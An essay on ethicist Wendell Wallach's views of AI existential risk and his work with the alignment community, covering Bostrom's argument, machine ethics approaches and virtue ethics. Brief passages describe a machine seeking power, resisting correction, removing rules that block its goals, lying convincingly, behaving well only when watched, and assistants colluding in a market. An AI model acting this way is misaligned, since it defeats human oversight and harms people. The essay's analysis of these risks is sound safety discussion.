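# Wendell Wallach on AI existential risk and the alignment community

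## What did Wallach and the alignment researchers each set out to do, and how did they come to work together?

Wendell Wallach (born 1946) is an American scholar of the ethics and governance of emerging technologies. With the philosopher Colin Allen he wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), an early survey of attempts to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In 2015 he published *A Dangerous Master*, a primer for general readers on what could go wrong with new technologies. For much of that time he has worked close to, and sometimes with, the alignment community, the researchers who try to get AI systems to pursue what people value. Many of them fear that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person at most mental tasks, would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Wallach regards superintelligence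 as speculative and gives priority to present harms.

Wallach came to the subject from business. He founded two computer consulting companies, whose clients included PepsiCo International and the State of Connecticut. As he told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he turned the companies over to their employees because he had books he wanted to write, then realised he was behind on cognitive science. This eventually led him to the first meeting of a technology and ethics group at Yale, started by Bonnie Kaplan and Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom left about a year later, Kaplan had an accident a year after that, and Wallach took over as chair. He led the group for eleven years, according to the think tank HCSS, and later became a fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, where he co-directed a programme on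 AI and equality. His Carnegie Council profile now lists him as a former fellow.

### Machine ethics, friendly AI and value alignment

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computers and robots take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Wallach took it up after meeting Allen at a conference in Baden-Baden. They and a third colleague, Iva Smit, called the topic "machine morality", but Michael and Susan Anderson's preferred label, "machine ethics", prevailed. The problems were often small, such as what a robot that delivers drugs to a housebound patient should do if the patient refuses them.

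Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the project of making a superintelligent system safe and beneficial to humans. The project was based at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Value alignment, the technical project of getting AI systems to pursue what people value, came later, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell was among those who proposed it. The worry behind it is that any goal people write down leaves out conditions that a person would take for granted. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the example of a robot barista that is told to get coffee to customers ever more quickly and learns that the quickest way is to throw it in their faces. Her essay appears in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a 2018 report by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues for the Hastings Center, a bioethics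 think tank.

In the same volume, Russell proposed to stop giving machines fixed goals. His group's method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the human and the machine as players in a game. The human prefers some outcomes to others and mostly behaves accordingly. The machine scores well only if the human gets those outcomes, but it starts out unsure which they are and has to infer them from what the human does. Russell reports that the best strategies for such a machine are deferential, so it has reason to ask permission, let people switch it off, and act cautiously when guidance is unclear.

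In Wallach's account, the fields differed most in where they began. Machine ethicists were thinking about first steps with simple systems and expected capabilities to develop gradually. Friendly AI and value alignment researchers presumed a machine of very high intelligence and asked how to align it; "they tended to start from that level," he told the Future of Life Institute podcast.

Usage at the time was less tidy than that line suggests. Wallach's entry in *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of conference biographies from the Future of Life Institute, listed "friendly AI" as one of four names for the field that *Moral Machines* maps. Still, the groups did differ in outlook, and they did so before any contact between them that Wallach describes. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) said he was sceptical of the "singularity", the predicted moment when machines overtake human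 intelligence, and complained that its believers assume intelligence is a computational process.

The two fields also wanted different things from the machine. Vallor pointed out that an aligned machine could be entirely amoral in its own reasoning as long as its behaviour matched human values. Machine ethicists wanted the machine itself to have some capacity for moral reasoning, and many of them thought this might be the only reliable way to make it safe. Russell disagreed. He imagined Alice and Bob, who each give a dollar to a homeless mother, Alice by reflex and Bob after real reflection. One might value Bob's thoughtfulness for its own sake, but Russell argued that if Alice and Bob are machines with no inner experience, it makes no moral difference which computation produced the gift. His example assumes that the two act identically, so it doesn't address the ethicists' main concern,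 which was that in situations nobody had foreseen, a machine that has learned only the pattern of good behaviour might act differently from one that can reason about it.

### The chart of autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen chart gradual development on two axes, which they first worked out with Smit. One axis is autonomy, roughly how far a thing acts without a person directing it, and the other is sensitivity to ethical considerations. Any tool can be placed on the chart. A hammer sits at the origin because it has neither autonomy nor sensitivity. A thermostat is very close to the origin because it switches the heating by itself but responds only to temperature.

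Semicircles divide the rest of the chart into stages. In *operational morality*, the designers can foresee more or less every situation the system will meet and program its responses in advance. Such a system has the values of its engineers or, as Wallach put it in the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), more or less those of the companies they work for. *Functional morality* begins where the designers can no longer foresee every situation, so the system needs its own procedures for analysing a case and choosing an appropriate action. Wallach's example is a self-driving car. *Full moral agency*, at the far corner, is the standing of a human adult who can answer for their actions.

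Functional morality still seems the right region for the AI agents of 2026. A user gives such an agent a goal in ordinary language, and it then picks its own steps, writes and runs code, and uses websites and other software, sometimes for hours. Nobody can list in advance what it will run into, so by Wallach and Allen's test it has moved beyond operational morality. It is far along the autonomy axis, but its position on the other axis, ethical sensitivity, is disputed. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing and then on judgements of good and bad answers. The resulting system can identify the moral considerations in a case and discuss them fluently, but it may not give them due weight when it acts. In the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), Wallach called the results of testing language models on basic ethical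 decisions "pretty mixed", and he would not have relied on GPT-4 without a human reviewing its decisions. He was judging models that are now well out of date.

The fit is imperfect in one respect. Wallach and Allen pictured engineers adding "ethical subroutines" to machines as the need arose, but nobody wrote a separate one for the typical language model, which learned most of its moral vocabulary from text along with everything else.

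### Puerto Rico, 2015

The groups met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015, at a closed conference held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers gave one long session to economics, one to how and when people might create human-level AI, and one to the "intelligence explosion". The intelligence explosion session covered whether friendly AI was possible, among other questions. Its speakers included Bostrom and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. Law and ethics shared the last morning. By Wallach's account, he and James Moor, a Dartmouth philosopher of computing, were the only two people present who had been active in machine ethics. FLI named neither as a speaker or panellist, and Wallach later called the two of them "backbenchers".

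He first heard the phrase "value alignment" there, and realised that most of the people using it had little or no idea that machine ethics existed. Wallach and colleagues wrote in their 2018 report that machine ethicists, and engineers who study accidents and resilience, were absent because the organisers evidently knew little about such work or did not consider it a high priority. Alignment researchers remember the same weekend as a breakthrough. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Nate Soares of MIRI later described it as a turning point, the start of serious academic attention to AI risk.

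Wallach has given different counts of the ethicists at the gathering. In 2019 he counted two people from machine ethics. In 2024 he said that 89 people attended, of whom "three or four" were actively involved in ethics, a few were lawyers, and the rest were computer scientists. The counts don't necessarily conflict, because the first covers only machine ethics, but the second is too low if "ethics" is read broadly. The 75 people with entries in the Future of Life Institute booklet include Wallach, Moor, Bostrom, the population ethicist Toby Ord, the moral psychologist Joshua Greene, and Heather Roff, who worked on the ethics of autonomous weapons. There were also several economists and physicists. If Wallach meant people working on the ethics of particular technologies, his number is about right, since he, Moor and Roff make three.

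### The grant and the three workshops

Musk committed ten million dollars to the Future of Life Institute for safety research during the meeting, and Wallach applied for a share. The institute's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* records a $180,000 grant, with Wallach as primary investigator, for three workshops that the Hastings Center would host. Russell and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, agreed to chair them with him, and the legal scholar Gary Marchant joined as the fourth chair. The premise of the workshops was that people in a dozen fields were working on parts of the same problem without knowing about one another, overlooking gaps and repeating each other's work.

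The first workshop took place in April 2016, according to Russell and to *Silo-Busting*, the slides Wallach (2017) showed at FLI's next conference, although the introduction to the final report puts the start of the series in autumn 2015. The second, in late 2016, was on value alignment and moral machines, and the third was in spring 2018. Each brought 20 to 25 people together for two days. Soares, Andrew Critch of Berkeley and Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy came from the alignment side, and Allen and the logician Selmer Bringsjord came from machine ethics. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman also took part.

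The ethicists and the AI researchers were at first skeptical of each other's ideas. Wallach and colleagues write that the AI researchers were open to the ethicists but doubted they had much to offer and tended to think they overcomplicated things. The ethicists found the alignment proposals naive. Participants also disagreed about time horizons. A few of those worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, doubted that ethical work on simple systems would help at all. Others thought that dwelling on AGI needlessly frightened the public. Russell made some progress by asking whether people wouldn't want work on controlling superintelligence to begin now if there were even a ten percent chance of it arriving within fifty years. Everyone in that workshop agreed that they should not dismiss the possibility.

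By the third workshop they had a case to work on together, a personal digital assistant that learns its owner's preferences and acts on them. It might spend money on the owner's behalf and negotiate with other people's assistants. The case raised the questions of how the assistant would weigh its owner's wishes against everyone else's, and what would stop a group of assistants from colluding to manipulate a market. They were looking ahead in 2018, but the case now describes fairly well what an AI agent can do. Their choice of it counts in favour of Wallach's view that near-term and long-term work overlap.

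The final report made three recommendations. The first was to hold an international congress on the governance of AI by November 2019, which would set up a new body to monitor the field. The second was that universities should train and reward scholars who can move between AI, social science and ethics. As part of the same recommendation, foundations and governments should fund research centres and as many approaches as possible to building human values into machines, whether their proponents call the work value alignment or machine ethics. The third was to conduct in-depth studies of AI in single sectors of the economy, starting with health care. Speakers from the project presented the recommendations in New York and at Yale on 4 December 2018, according to The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*.

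Wallach and colleagues call the workshops "seminal", but they organised them and concede that nobody can measure their influence. The best evidence from the alignment researchers is Russell's chapter. He had the basic idea of his method before the first workshop, so it did not come from the machine ethicists. But he credits the discussions with showing him how much the method depended on questions that philosophers and social scientists had long studied, such as how to combine the preferences of many people and what a machine should do when it can change the preferences it is meant to serve.

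### From convergence to displacement

Wallach has told this story at length at least twice, with different emphases. In 2019 he saw machine ethics and alignment converging. Alignment researchers had begun running experiments on simple systems, the only ones available, so he said that "in effect, they are machine ethics experiments". He expected each field to absorb the other's lessons. He said he cared about neither for its own sake, only that people talk to each other and give up "a kind of arrogance that I sometimes see happen on both sides". He thought the workshops had helped make that possible.

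In 2024 Wallach told the Carnegie Council that value alignment had become a "hot buzzword" that "pushed all the philosophers aside, at least for a while". He added that this was now breaking down, because alignment researchers who take on practical projects find that they need some of the ethics back. He had also said in 2019 that practice teaches the theorists humility, but in 2024 he described philosophers being excluded first, and he blamed only the alignment side. The setting may partly explain the change. In 2019 he was a guest on the podcast of the institute that had paid for his workshops, and in 2024 he was speaking at his own institution.

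"All the philosophers" is also too strong, because Bostrom is a philosopher and he spoke in the session on superintelligence. The people at the margins in Puerto Rico were the machine ethicists and the specialists in engineering ethics and system failure. FLI's programme supports Wallach on that narrower point.

His more recent links with safety groups amount to a few listings. Better Societies' *Wendell Wallach* lists him among the firm's AI safety experts. The firm runs an "AI Safety Accelerator" and, according to its site, also prepares companies' paperwork for the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, its *Future-proof your AI with the people shaping the field* listed him as one of 26 confirmed speakers for a summit, along with the AI risk researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Neither listing includes a statement from Wallach, so they are weak evidence of where he now stands with the alignment community.

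## How seriously does Wallach take the danger of superintelligence?

Wallach doubts that machines will one day outthink people and escape their control, though he does not dismiss the possibility. He has long thought that it is far off if it happens at all, and he wants other harms dealt with first. But the likelihood and timing of superintelligence do not settle how much priority it deserves. Even a small chance of a distant catastrophe can justify work now if the catastrophe is bad enough and the work takes long enough.

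### Bostrom's argument, and where Wallach parts from it

The best-known case for worry is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. Superintelligence is possible. A machine that reached about human level might also improve its own design and soon leave people far behind.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
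3. Most goals give a system reason to seek power and resist correction. Whatever it is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and acquires more resources.
4. People must therefore solve the control problem (how to keep a system more capable than its makers under their control) before they build such a system. A weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong, and by then its makers may not get a second attempt.

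Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were capable enough, it would turn the Earth into paperclips, including people and their cities. It would do this without ill will, because people contain matter it could use and might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. According to a review by the AI developer Goertzel (2015), Bostrom also wanted advanced AI to be heavily regulated and perhaps restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers.

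Wallach mainly disputes the claim that superintelligence is possible. In the podcast conversation *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), he called himself a "friendly skeptic" about machines that far exceed people in every cognitive ability. He thinks the dispute depends on whether everything the mind does is computation. People who believe that it is, and that evolution produced it, conclude that AGI will come eventually. Wallach finds this too simple, because he thinks the mind has subtleties that neither biochemistry nor computation captures. In 2021, he gave the Carnegie Council a different objection, that anyone who asks when a machine will be "as intelligent as us" assumes that intelligence is one thing, which a single system could have. He thinks it is many things, including street smarts and self-understanding, and that different people have different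 parts of it.

These doubts are about whether a machine could have a mind like a person's, which Bostrom's argument does not require. The machine only has to be better than people at the things that let them get their way, such as planning, persuasion, science and writing software. Wallach himself gave a good example. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, he said in the Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the program "did not play the game that Lee Sedol was playing". It had studied millions of games, against perhaps tens of thousands for Lee, and it won by doing something that had little in common with what he was doing. The point about many kinds of intelligence works better against the idea that one system will pass people at everything at about the same time. If abilities grow unevenly,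 a machine might depend on people for quite a while.

Wallach's view of AI goals is close to Bostrom's. He said in the same interview that an AI might fulfil its goal "in a stupid or dangerous manner". In a lecture from about 2018, he stressed that robots will not have empathy or other capacities beyond reasoning unless people build them in. Machine ethics would have little purpose if good values came with intelligence.

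Wallach neither defends nor attacks the argument that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In the lecture he said that people anxious about superintelligence expect it to get around any restraint, and he repeated the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that machines might treat us as house pets. But he presented this as other people's worry. This is a real gap, because power-seeking is the step that turns a badly chosen goal into a danger to everyone.

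As for solving the control problem beforehand, he agrees that the work should start early, though partly for a reason of his own.

### His statements from 2009 to 2026

*Moral Machines* (2009) discusses superintelligence in its last chapter, on dangers, rights and responsibilities. The chapter begins with the singularity and the challenge of making machines that equal or surpass human intelligence friendly to human concerns, then moves to liability and moral agency. *A Dangerous Master* (2015) ranges from synthetic biology to geoengineering and includes far-fetched catastrophes. Samantha Hubner, who interviewed Wallach for the Carnegie Council in 2024, recalled the book's story of a few scientists who fought to keep the Large Hadron Collider switched off because they feared it would create a black hole.

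In September 2016 Wallach called superintelligence "a very distant prospect" and said that he and many others questioned whether anyone could achieve it. He then praised the engineers who reply that by the time we know whether it is achievable, it may be too late to ask whether it is manageable. He applauded their early work on control and value alignment, saying it would also help with near-term problems. He told the Carnegie Council that he objected to the habit of jumping from today's machines straight to superintelligence. He expected many stages in between, each with "inflection points" at which people could decide whether to go on. For example, a self-driving car might kill a hitchhiker who had never agreed to take part in the experiment, and the public might then turn against the technology.

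In his lecture of about 2018, Wallach most clearly separates the likelihood of superintelligence, its timing and the priority it deserves. He said he tried to "play down these more speculative possibilities", though he knew no better than his audience whether or when they would come about. He gave superintelligence low priority because there were many thresholds to cross first, and because talk about it distracted people from ethical problems that had already arrived.

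In 2019 Wallach said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that AGI was "still so highly speculative" that he did not yet see it as much of a matter for governments. Yet he often showed audiences a slide of two robots kneeling over a human corpse, and told them that we may be "inventing the human species as we have known it out of existence". He called this possibility melodramatic. He used the slide to argue for putting values and safeguards in place now, while people could still influence the technology's direction.

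He also said he was "highly skeptical" that machines would come close to embodied understanding in the next hundred years. He meant, roughly, the grasp of a situation that people have as living, feeling creatures. This forecast is about humanlike understanding, so someone could accept it and still expect a dangerously capable machine within ten years.

His tone was a little darker in 2021, when he told the Carnegie Council of a "looming threat" of machines smarter than people. He still thought they were a long way off and described predictions of AGI in ten to a hundred years as hype, though he added that even a hundred years doesn't seem so long to a man in his seventies. He said AI was very bad at situational awareness, common sense, emotional intelligence and understanding what words mean, and he expected some forms of intelligence to remain with people for the next few decades, "if not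 much longer".

By June 2024 Wallach had seen what large language models could do. He reacted mainly with caution about forecasts, because he had heard so many bad ones. He told the Carnegie Council about a transhumanist conference 23 years earlier, where everyone thought tiny machines would be repairing cells in our bloodstreams within a decade. In his conversation with Byford later that month, he admitted that everyone had been surprised by how much apparent intelligence came out of systems that only play with language. But he thought many computer scientists who had shortened their forecasts for AGI were now lengthening them again as they came to understand the flaws of generative AI. He was less afraid of superintelligence than of systems "that humans attribute more intelligence to than the systems really have". He worried that people would let such systems make critical decisions without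 knowing what rare but disastrous things they might do.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. In the episode description for Untapped Ventures' *Is Big Tech Shaping The Future Of AI?* (2025), the host promises to explain "why rogue superintelligence isn't the biggest threat". The wording isn't Wallach's, but the segment on whether AI will take over the world is the longest in the episode, at 11 of its 49 minutes. Steffen Kirkegaard's write-up of a 2026 interview, *A Yale ethicist who has studied AI for 25 years*, reports that Wallach sees the real danger in a lack of moral intelligence and thinks that fixating on superintelligence distracts people from present problems. Kirkegaard doesn't quote him on any of this, and the article also promotes a recruitment service. The paraphrase is still plausible, because Wallach had complained of distraction in the 2018 lecture. Neither source gives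 his current view of how soon superintelligence might come.

### The harms he puts first

The present harms that Wallach comes back to most often are manipulation, job loss, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Wallach described manipulation to the Future of Life Institute podcast as a real-time process. Sensors and software read a person's face and emotions, a database holds their past behaviour, and a company or political campaign uses both to send signals aimed at that person's known weaknesses. He also considered what would happen if automation replaced America's 1.7 million long-haul truck drivers over ten years. About 14,000 would lose their jobs every month, and the economy would have to create suitable work for them at the same rate, on top of jobs for new workers and for everyone else whom machines had displaced. He did not think it could, and he imagined truckers parking across the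 interstate highways in protest.

His argument about inequality follows from this. He told the Carnegie Council that when a robot takes over a job, all the productivity gains go to the owners of capital. He cited an estimate that the top ten percent of Americans held 84 percent of all financial instruments.

Wallach fears that autonomous weapons could cause "flash wars", like the flash crashes that trading programs have caused on Wall Street. Two countries' weapons would react to each other in ways that nobody understood, and a thousand people might die before anyone could intervene. He also fears that such weapons would weaken the principle that some person or organisation must answer for the harm a machine does.

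Several of these are already problems of control. In a flash war, for example, people lose control of machines that need not be especially intelligent. In *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines* (Shelton, 2016), Wallach warned that without a ban on autonomous weapons, the dangers in AI development would "increase exponentially". So he expects long-term risks, if they come, to grow out of the decisions people make about near-term ones.

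He also acknowledges a debt to the people who worry about superintelligence. He told Shelton that the few scholars who called for responsible innovation in AI had been "in the wilderness" until deep learning revived fears of superintelligence. Later in 2016 he called the fears raised by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates a "two-edged sword" and said they had brought sudden attention to people like him who worked on near-term problems. He did not say what the drawback was, but he had just complained that newspapers put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI.

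His experience counts against the common view that concern about superintelligence competes with concern about present-day AI. Seth Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Concern about superintelligence can be a distraction, but in Wallach's case it also brought in the money for three workshops. Baum thinks many measures address both concerns. For example, nobody knows how to stop a machine from causing bad side effects while it pursues its goal. This matters for a drone that is meant to kill terrorists and must not kill civilians, and it would matter for a superintelligence that trades stocks and must not attack people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), who are among the researchers most worried about superintelligence,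 have also treated the two together. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* begins with near-future issues and then turns to machines that approach human intelligence.

### Does "too late to wait" undercut his priorities?

In 2016 Wallach applauded the engineers who argued that waiting for certainty might leave too little time. If he accepts their reasoning, whether superintelligence is "distant" matters less than it seems to. If learning to control a superintelligence takes twenty years of research, the work has to begin twenty years before the machine arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. The urgency therefore depends on the chance that it arrives within twenty years, not on the most likely date. Someone who thinks 2100 is the most likely date, but sees a ten percent chance of arrival within twenty years, should accept a ten percent chance that research started now would finish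 too late.

Wallach can accept that argument for starting now and keep his ranking, because it doesn't establish how much of society's effort should go to control and how much to lost jobs or autonomous weapons. He also hasn't asked for money to move from one to the other. In 2024 he complained to the Carnegie Council that hardly any money went into AI safety and security research compared with the billions spent on expanding large language models.

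The concession causes him more trouble over which research to support. He welcomed early work on control because it would help with near-term problems, but some of it may not. For instance, a delivery robot hardly raises the question of how to supervise a system that is better than its supervisors at everything they can check. If near-term usefulness is the test, this sort of work gets little support, even though it would be the hardest to finish in a hurry. His own approach to ethics also gives a reason to support it. He told Byford that anyone weighing a course of action must consider outcomes with a high impact and a low probability, and superintelligence is one of these even on his own view of the odds.

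His best reply is that capabilities will grow in stages, so people will learn from each stage and can stop at a bad one. This only works if the stages last long enough for people to notice what is happening, and if someone is then willing to act. Wallach is pessimistic about this. He told Shelton that the windows for shaping a technology "open and close very quickly", and by 2024 he saw neither the will nor the governance to manage AI and doubted that either would come before "some relatively major tragedy". People can learn from a tragedy with most technologies, but Bostrom argues that they may not get another chance with superintelligence.

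### Is it still distant?

Wallach made his more detailed remarks on timing between 2016 and 2024, and some are now out of date. In 2021 he told the Carnegie Council that nobody could yet build common sense or a grasp of meaning into a machine, and that it was "anybody's guess" when anyone would. Within three years language models had surprised him. By 2026, AI agents could take a goal in ordinary language and work towards it for hours, choosing their own steps.

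Wallach could reply that such an agent still doesn't understand what it is doing, and he may be right. But Bostrom's argument depends on abilities that include planning and carrying out long pieces of work, and machines gained these quickly. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If it takes just four years to go from a chatbot to an agent that works by itself, some of Wallach's stages may be too short for a public debate, let alone a law. This progress counts against his 2024 impression that AGI was receding, and "very distant" is no longer a safe assumption to plan on, though none of this shows that machines have embodied understanding or that superintelligence is close.

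The forecasts Wallach mentions are little more reassuring. He told Byford that in some earlier surveys many computer scientists expected AGI within fifty years, and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it this decade. When Russell asked one of the workshops about the same fifty-year span, everyone agreed not to dismiss the possibility. Wallach is right that such dates deserve little trust. He pointed out that the founders of AI expected a machine to play chess like a grandmaster within a decade, and it took about four. But progress can also come sooner than expected, as it did when language models surprised him.

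## Why does he doubt that technical alignment alone can make machines trustworthy?

Wallach also disagrees with the alignment community about what would make a machine trustworthy, regardless of when superintelligence might arrive. Alignment researchers mostly try to give a machine the right goals or let it work out what people prefer. Wallach thinks a machine needs moral competence, meaning the many abilities involved in noticing, weighing and acting on moral considerations. He considers reasoning only one of these abilities.

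In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen ask only that a machine monitor and adjust its own behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This standard is modest and doesn't require consciousness, but it is still hard to meet.

### The medic and the knife

In 2024 Wallach gave the Carnegie Council a brief example of a problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. If a robot on a battlefield sees a medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier, how would it know that the medic isn't about to harm him? The example is also a good test of the approaches that he and Allen describe.

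A top-down approach programs the machine to follow a rule or a moral theory. A robot that must prevent harm sees a medic about to cut into a wounded soldier and grabs the medic's arm. Its programmers could add an exception for medics, but then it would stand by while an enemy in a stolen medic's uniform killed the soldier. A utilitarian robot, which picks whatever does the most good overall, has to compare the results of cutting and not cutting by estimating how much blood the soldier has lost, how skilled the medic is and how soon a helicopter will come. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach pointed out that such calculations take extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology. He concluded that nobody can reduce ethics to a simple algorithm.

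In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from experience, and its trainers reward it for good behaviour. The robot might study thousands of films of people holding knives over the injured, each labelled as treatment or attack. It could learn to classify them very accurately and still have learned the wrong thing. If every medic in the films wore a red cross, the robot might have learned to trust the red cross, and it would then tackle a village doctor without one who was saving the soldier's life.

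Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, had similar trouble. Its makers trained a language model partly on people's moral judgements, and users could type in any situation and get a short verdict. Colin Allen, who is unconnected to the institute, discussed it with Wallach on a Carnegie Council podcast. He said that Delphi rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but genocide as acceptable if it saved enough people. He also got the verdict that putting such a system online was unacceptable. Allen agreed with Delphi's makers that the top-down approach doesn't work by itself, but he complained that they had dismissed it without considering combining it with bottom-up learning.

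Such a hybrid pairs quick, learned responses with explicit reasoning that can correct them. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, sketched one based on LIDA, Franklin's computer model of human cognition. About five to ten times a second, LIDA takes in its surroundings and compares them with its memory. Small programs then search the result, each for one kind of feature, and thousands of these programs could search for morally relevant features. Programs that find related things form coalitions, which compete for attention. The system broadcasts the winner's findings to all its parts and selects an action. One coalition might form around the blade and the soldier's cry, and another around the bandages and the open medical kit. A hard decision takes many cycles of deliberation, and later reflection can change how the system reacts the next time. Wallach and his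 colleagues said that the only way to find out how well the parts fit together was to build such systems.

Even a good hybrid needs information that reasoning cannot provide. It would come from what Wallach and Allen call "suprarational" faculties, which include emotions, empathy, social skills, a body, consciousness and a theory of mind (the ability to recognise that other people have beliefs and intentions of their own). The robot most needs a theory of mind, to tell a medic from a murderer when both may make the same first cut. Empathy would alert it to the soldier's pain but might also mislead it, since treatment hurts too. Wallach (2007) argued that some kinds of moral reasoning require a body, although a computer that runs driverless trains could probably do without one.

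### Should machines make moral decisions at all?

Some philosophers think the whole project is a mistake. Steve Torrance, whose view Wallach and colleagues discuss, holds that moral thinking grew out of our species' biological history and that only living organisms can be sentient. He argues that without sentience a machine cannot have the empathy a moral agent needs. Another objection is that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and that moral advice gets some of its force from the life the adviser has led. On this view, a machine could only imitate ethics because it has not led a life.

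Wallach and colleagues thought Torrance's view deserved serious consideration, but replied that not every moral problem calls for empathy. In his lecture of about 2018, Wallach called it "a very dangerous road" to let robots pretend to have empathy.

His main answer to these critics is practical. He wrote in 2009 that even if machines can never be true moral agents, people still have to build some moral decision-making into them to keep them from doing harm, unless people stop giving autonomous machines an ever wider range of tasks. A critic could choose to stop, at least for some tasks. The battlefield robot could call a human operator to decide whether to stop the medic, though this works only if the operator can answer before the soldier dies.

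### The problem of motive

The robot can do only limited damage if it makes the wrong decision about the medic. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), who both worked at MIRI, asked what would happen if a machine with almost unlimited power followed a moral theory. They imagine a genie who will return in fifty years, ask for a set of moral principles and enforce it throughout the universe forever. The genie takes its instructions literally. If people tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single experience. If they tell it to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If they tell it to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

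Rules don't work any better. If programmers add a rule on top of the machine's goals, the rule obstructs those goals, and a powerful enough machine will remove or get around it. If they write the rule into the goals, they have to define words like "harm" and "human" exactly.

Muehlhauser and Helm also reject bottom-up learning for such a machine. They repeat an old, possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

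This is close to what Wallach says, but the remedies differ. Wallach wants to combine the two approaches and add the suprarational faculties. Muehlhauser and Helm think it more promising to work out what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had, and to make that the machine's goal. They admit they don't know whose values to use or how far different people's values would converge.

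They also argue that we have no reason to expect moral argument to move a machine just because it is good at achieving its goals. This is a problem for Wallach, because most of the faculties he lists help a machine understand a situation, and knowing what is right doesn't supply the motive to do it. If the robot's only goal is to get the soldier to the helicopter by noon, it may push the medic aside even though it understands him perfectly. A good theory of mind might even make the robot more dangerous, since it could lie to the medic more convincingly.

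Wallach saw part of this problem early. Wallach (2007) suggested that machines might have a moral advantage over people because they lack base motives such as greed. He added that this assumes nobody programs such motives into them, and that greed might prove essential if machines evolve. But a machine without greed may still not care about anyone. In 2009 he wrote that future machines might want to override their restraints. He argued that moral propensities should therefore be part of a system's foundations and not "add-ons", but he didn't explain how to build them in.

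### Virtue instead of value alignment

His fullest answer is a chapter he wrote with Vallor, *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020). Virtue ethics is the tradition that puts good character, such as honesty or courage, ahead of rules and results. The argument of the chapter goes roughly like this:

1. People who work on aligning superintelligent AI tend to use concepts that suit computation. These include utility functions (which score how good each outcome is), system goals, agent preferences and value optimizers.
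2. None of these concepts has ethical significance in itself.
3. A project that replaces ethical concepts with these may therefore lose something that matters.
4. People can be assured that an AI at or above human level is safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character.
5. In the long run, then, AI safety research should aim at virtue and not at value alignment.

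The second premise seems right, because a utility function can rank paperclips above people as easily as the reverse, whereas calling someone kind already means saying something good about them.

But the fourth premise doesn't follow from it. Kind people have brains made of cells that have no ethical significance in themselves either. A machine that engineers describe in terms of utility functions might still behave exactly as a kind person would, and that would be enough for Russell, who cared about what the machine does rather than how it reaches its decision.

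So Wallach and Vallor need a separate reason to think that character makes a machine safer. The most plausible one is the machine ethicists' old concern about situations nobody foresaw. A robot that has learned not to interfere with surgery and a robot that cares about the soldier will usually both leave the medic alone. But if the medic collapses halfway through the operation, the first robot may still not interfere, while the second will look for a way to stop the soldier's bleeding.

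Virtue also fits what Wallach had said about hybrids. People become brave partly by practice, which is bottom-up, but they also have an idea of courage that they can use to correct themselves. In his lecture, Wallach described virtue ethics as a hybrid for this sort of reason. He also recalled telling Russell, when he first heard him talk about value alignment, that it sounded like a bottom-up approach, which by Wallach's own account is only half of what a machine needs.

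Virtue and alignment may not be rivals. In *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), Berberich and Diepold argue that machines could solve the value alignment problem by imitating people of exemplary character. If they are right, virtue is one way of aligning a machine. But the philosopher Jakob Stenseke noted that hardly any technical work had tried to implement virtue ethics in machines.

The word "assured" also raises a difficulty, because a machine that behaves well only when people are watching would pass many of the same tests as a machine with good character. Virtue might make a machine safer but also be harder to check for than obedience.

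Wallach also doesn't think that philosophers have a finished theory to offer. When he introduced Vallor on a Carnegie Council podcast (2022), he said they had both voiced concern that ethical philosophy was inadequate for the problems AI poses.

### The exchange with Lucas Perry

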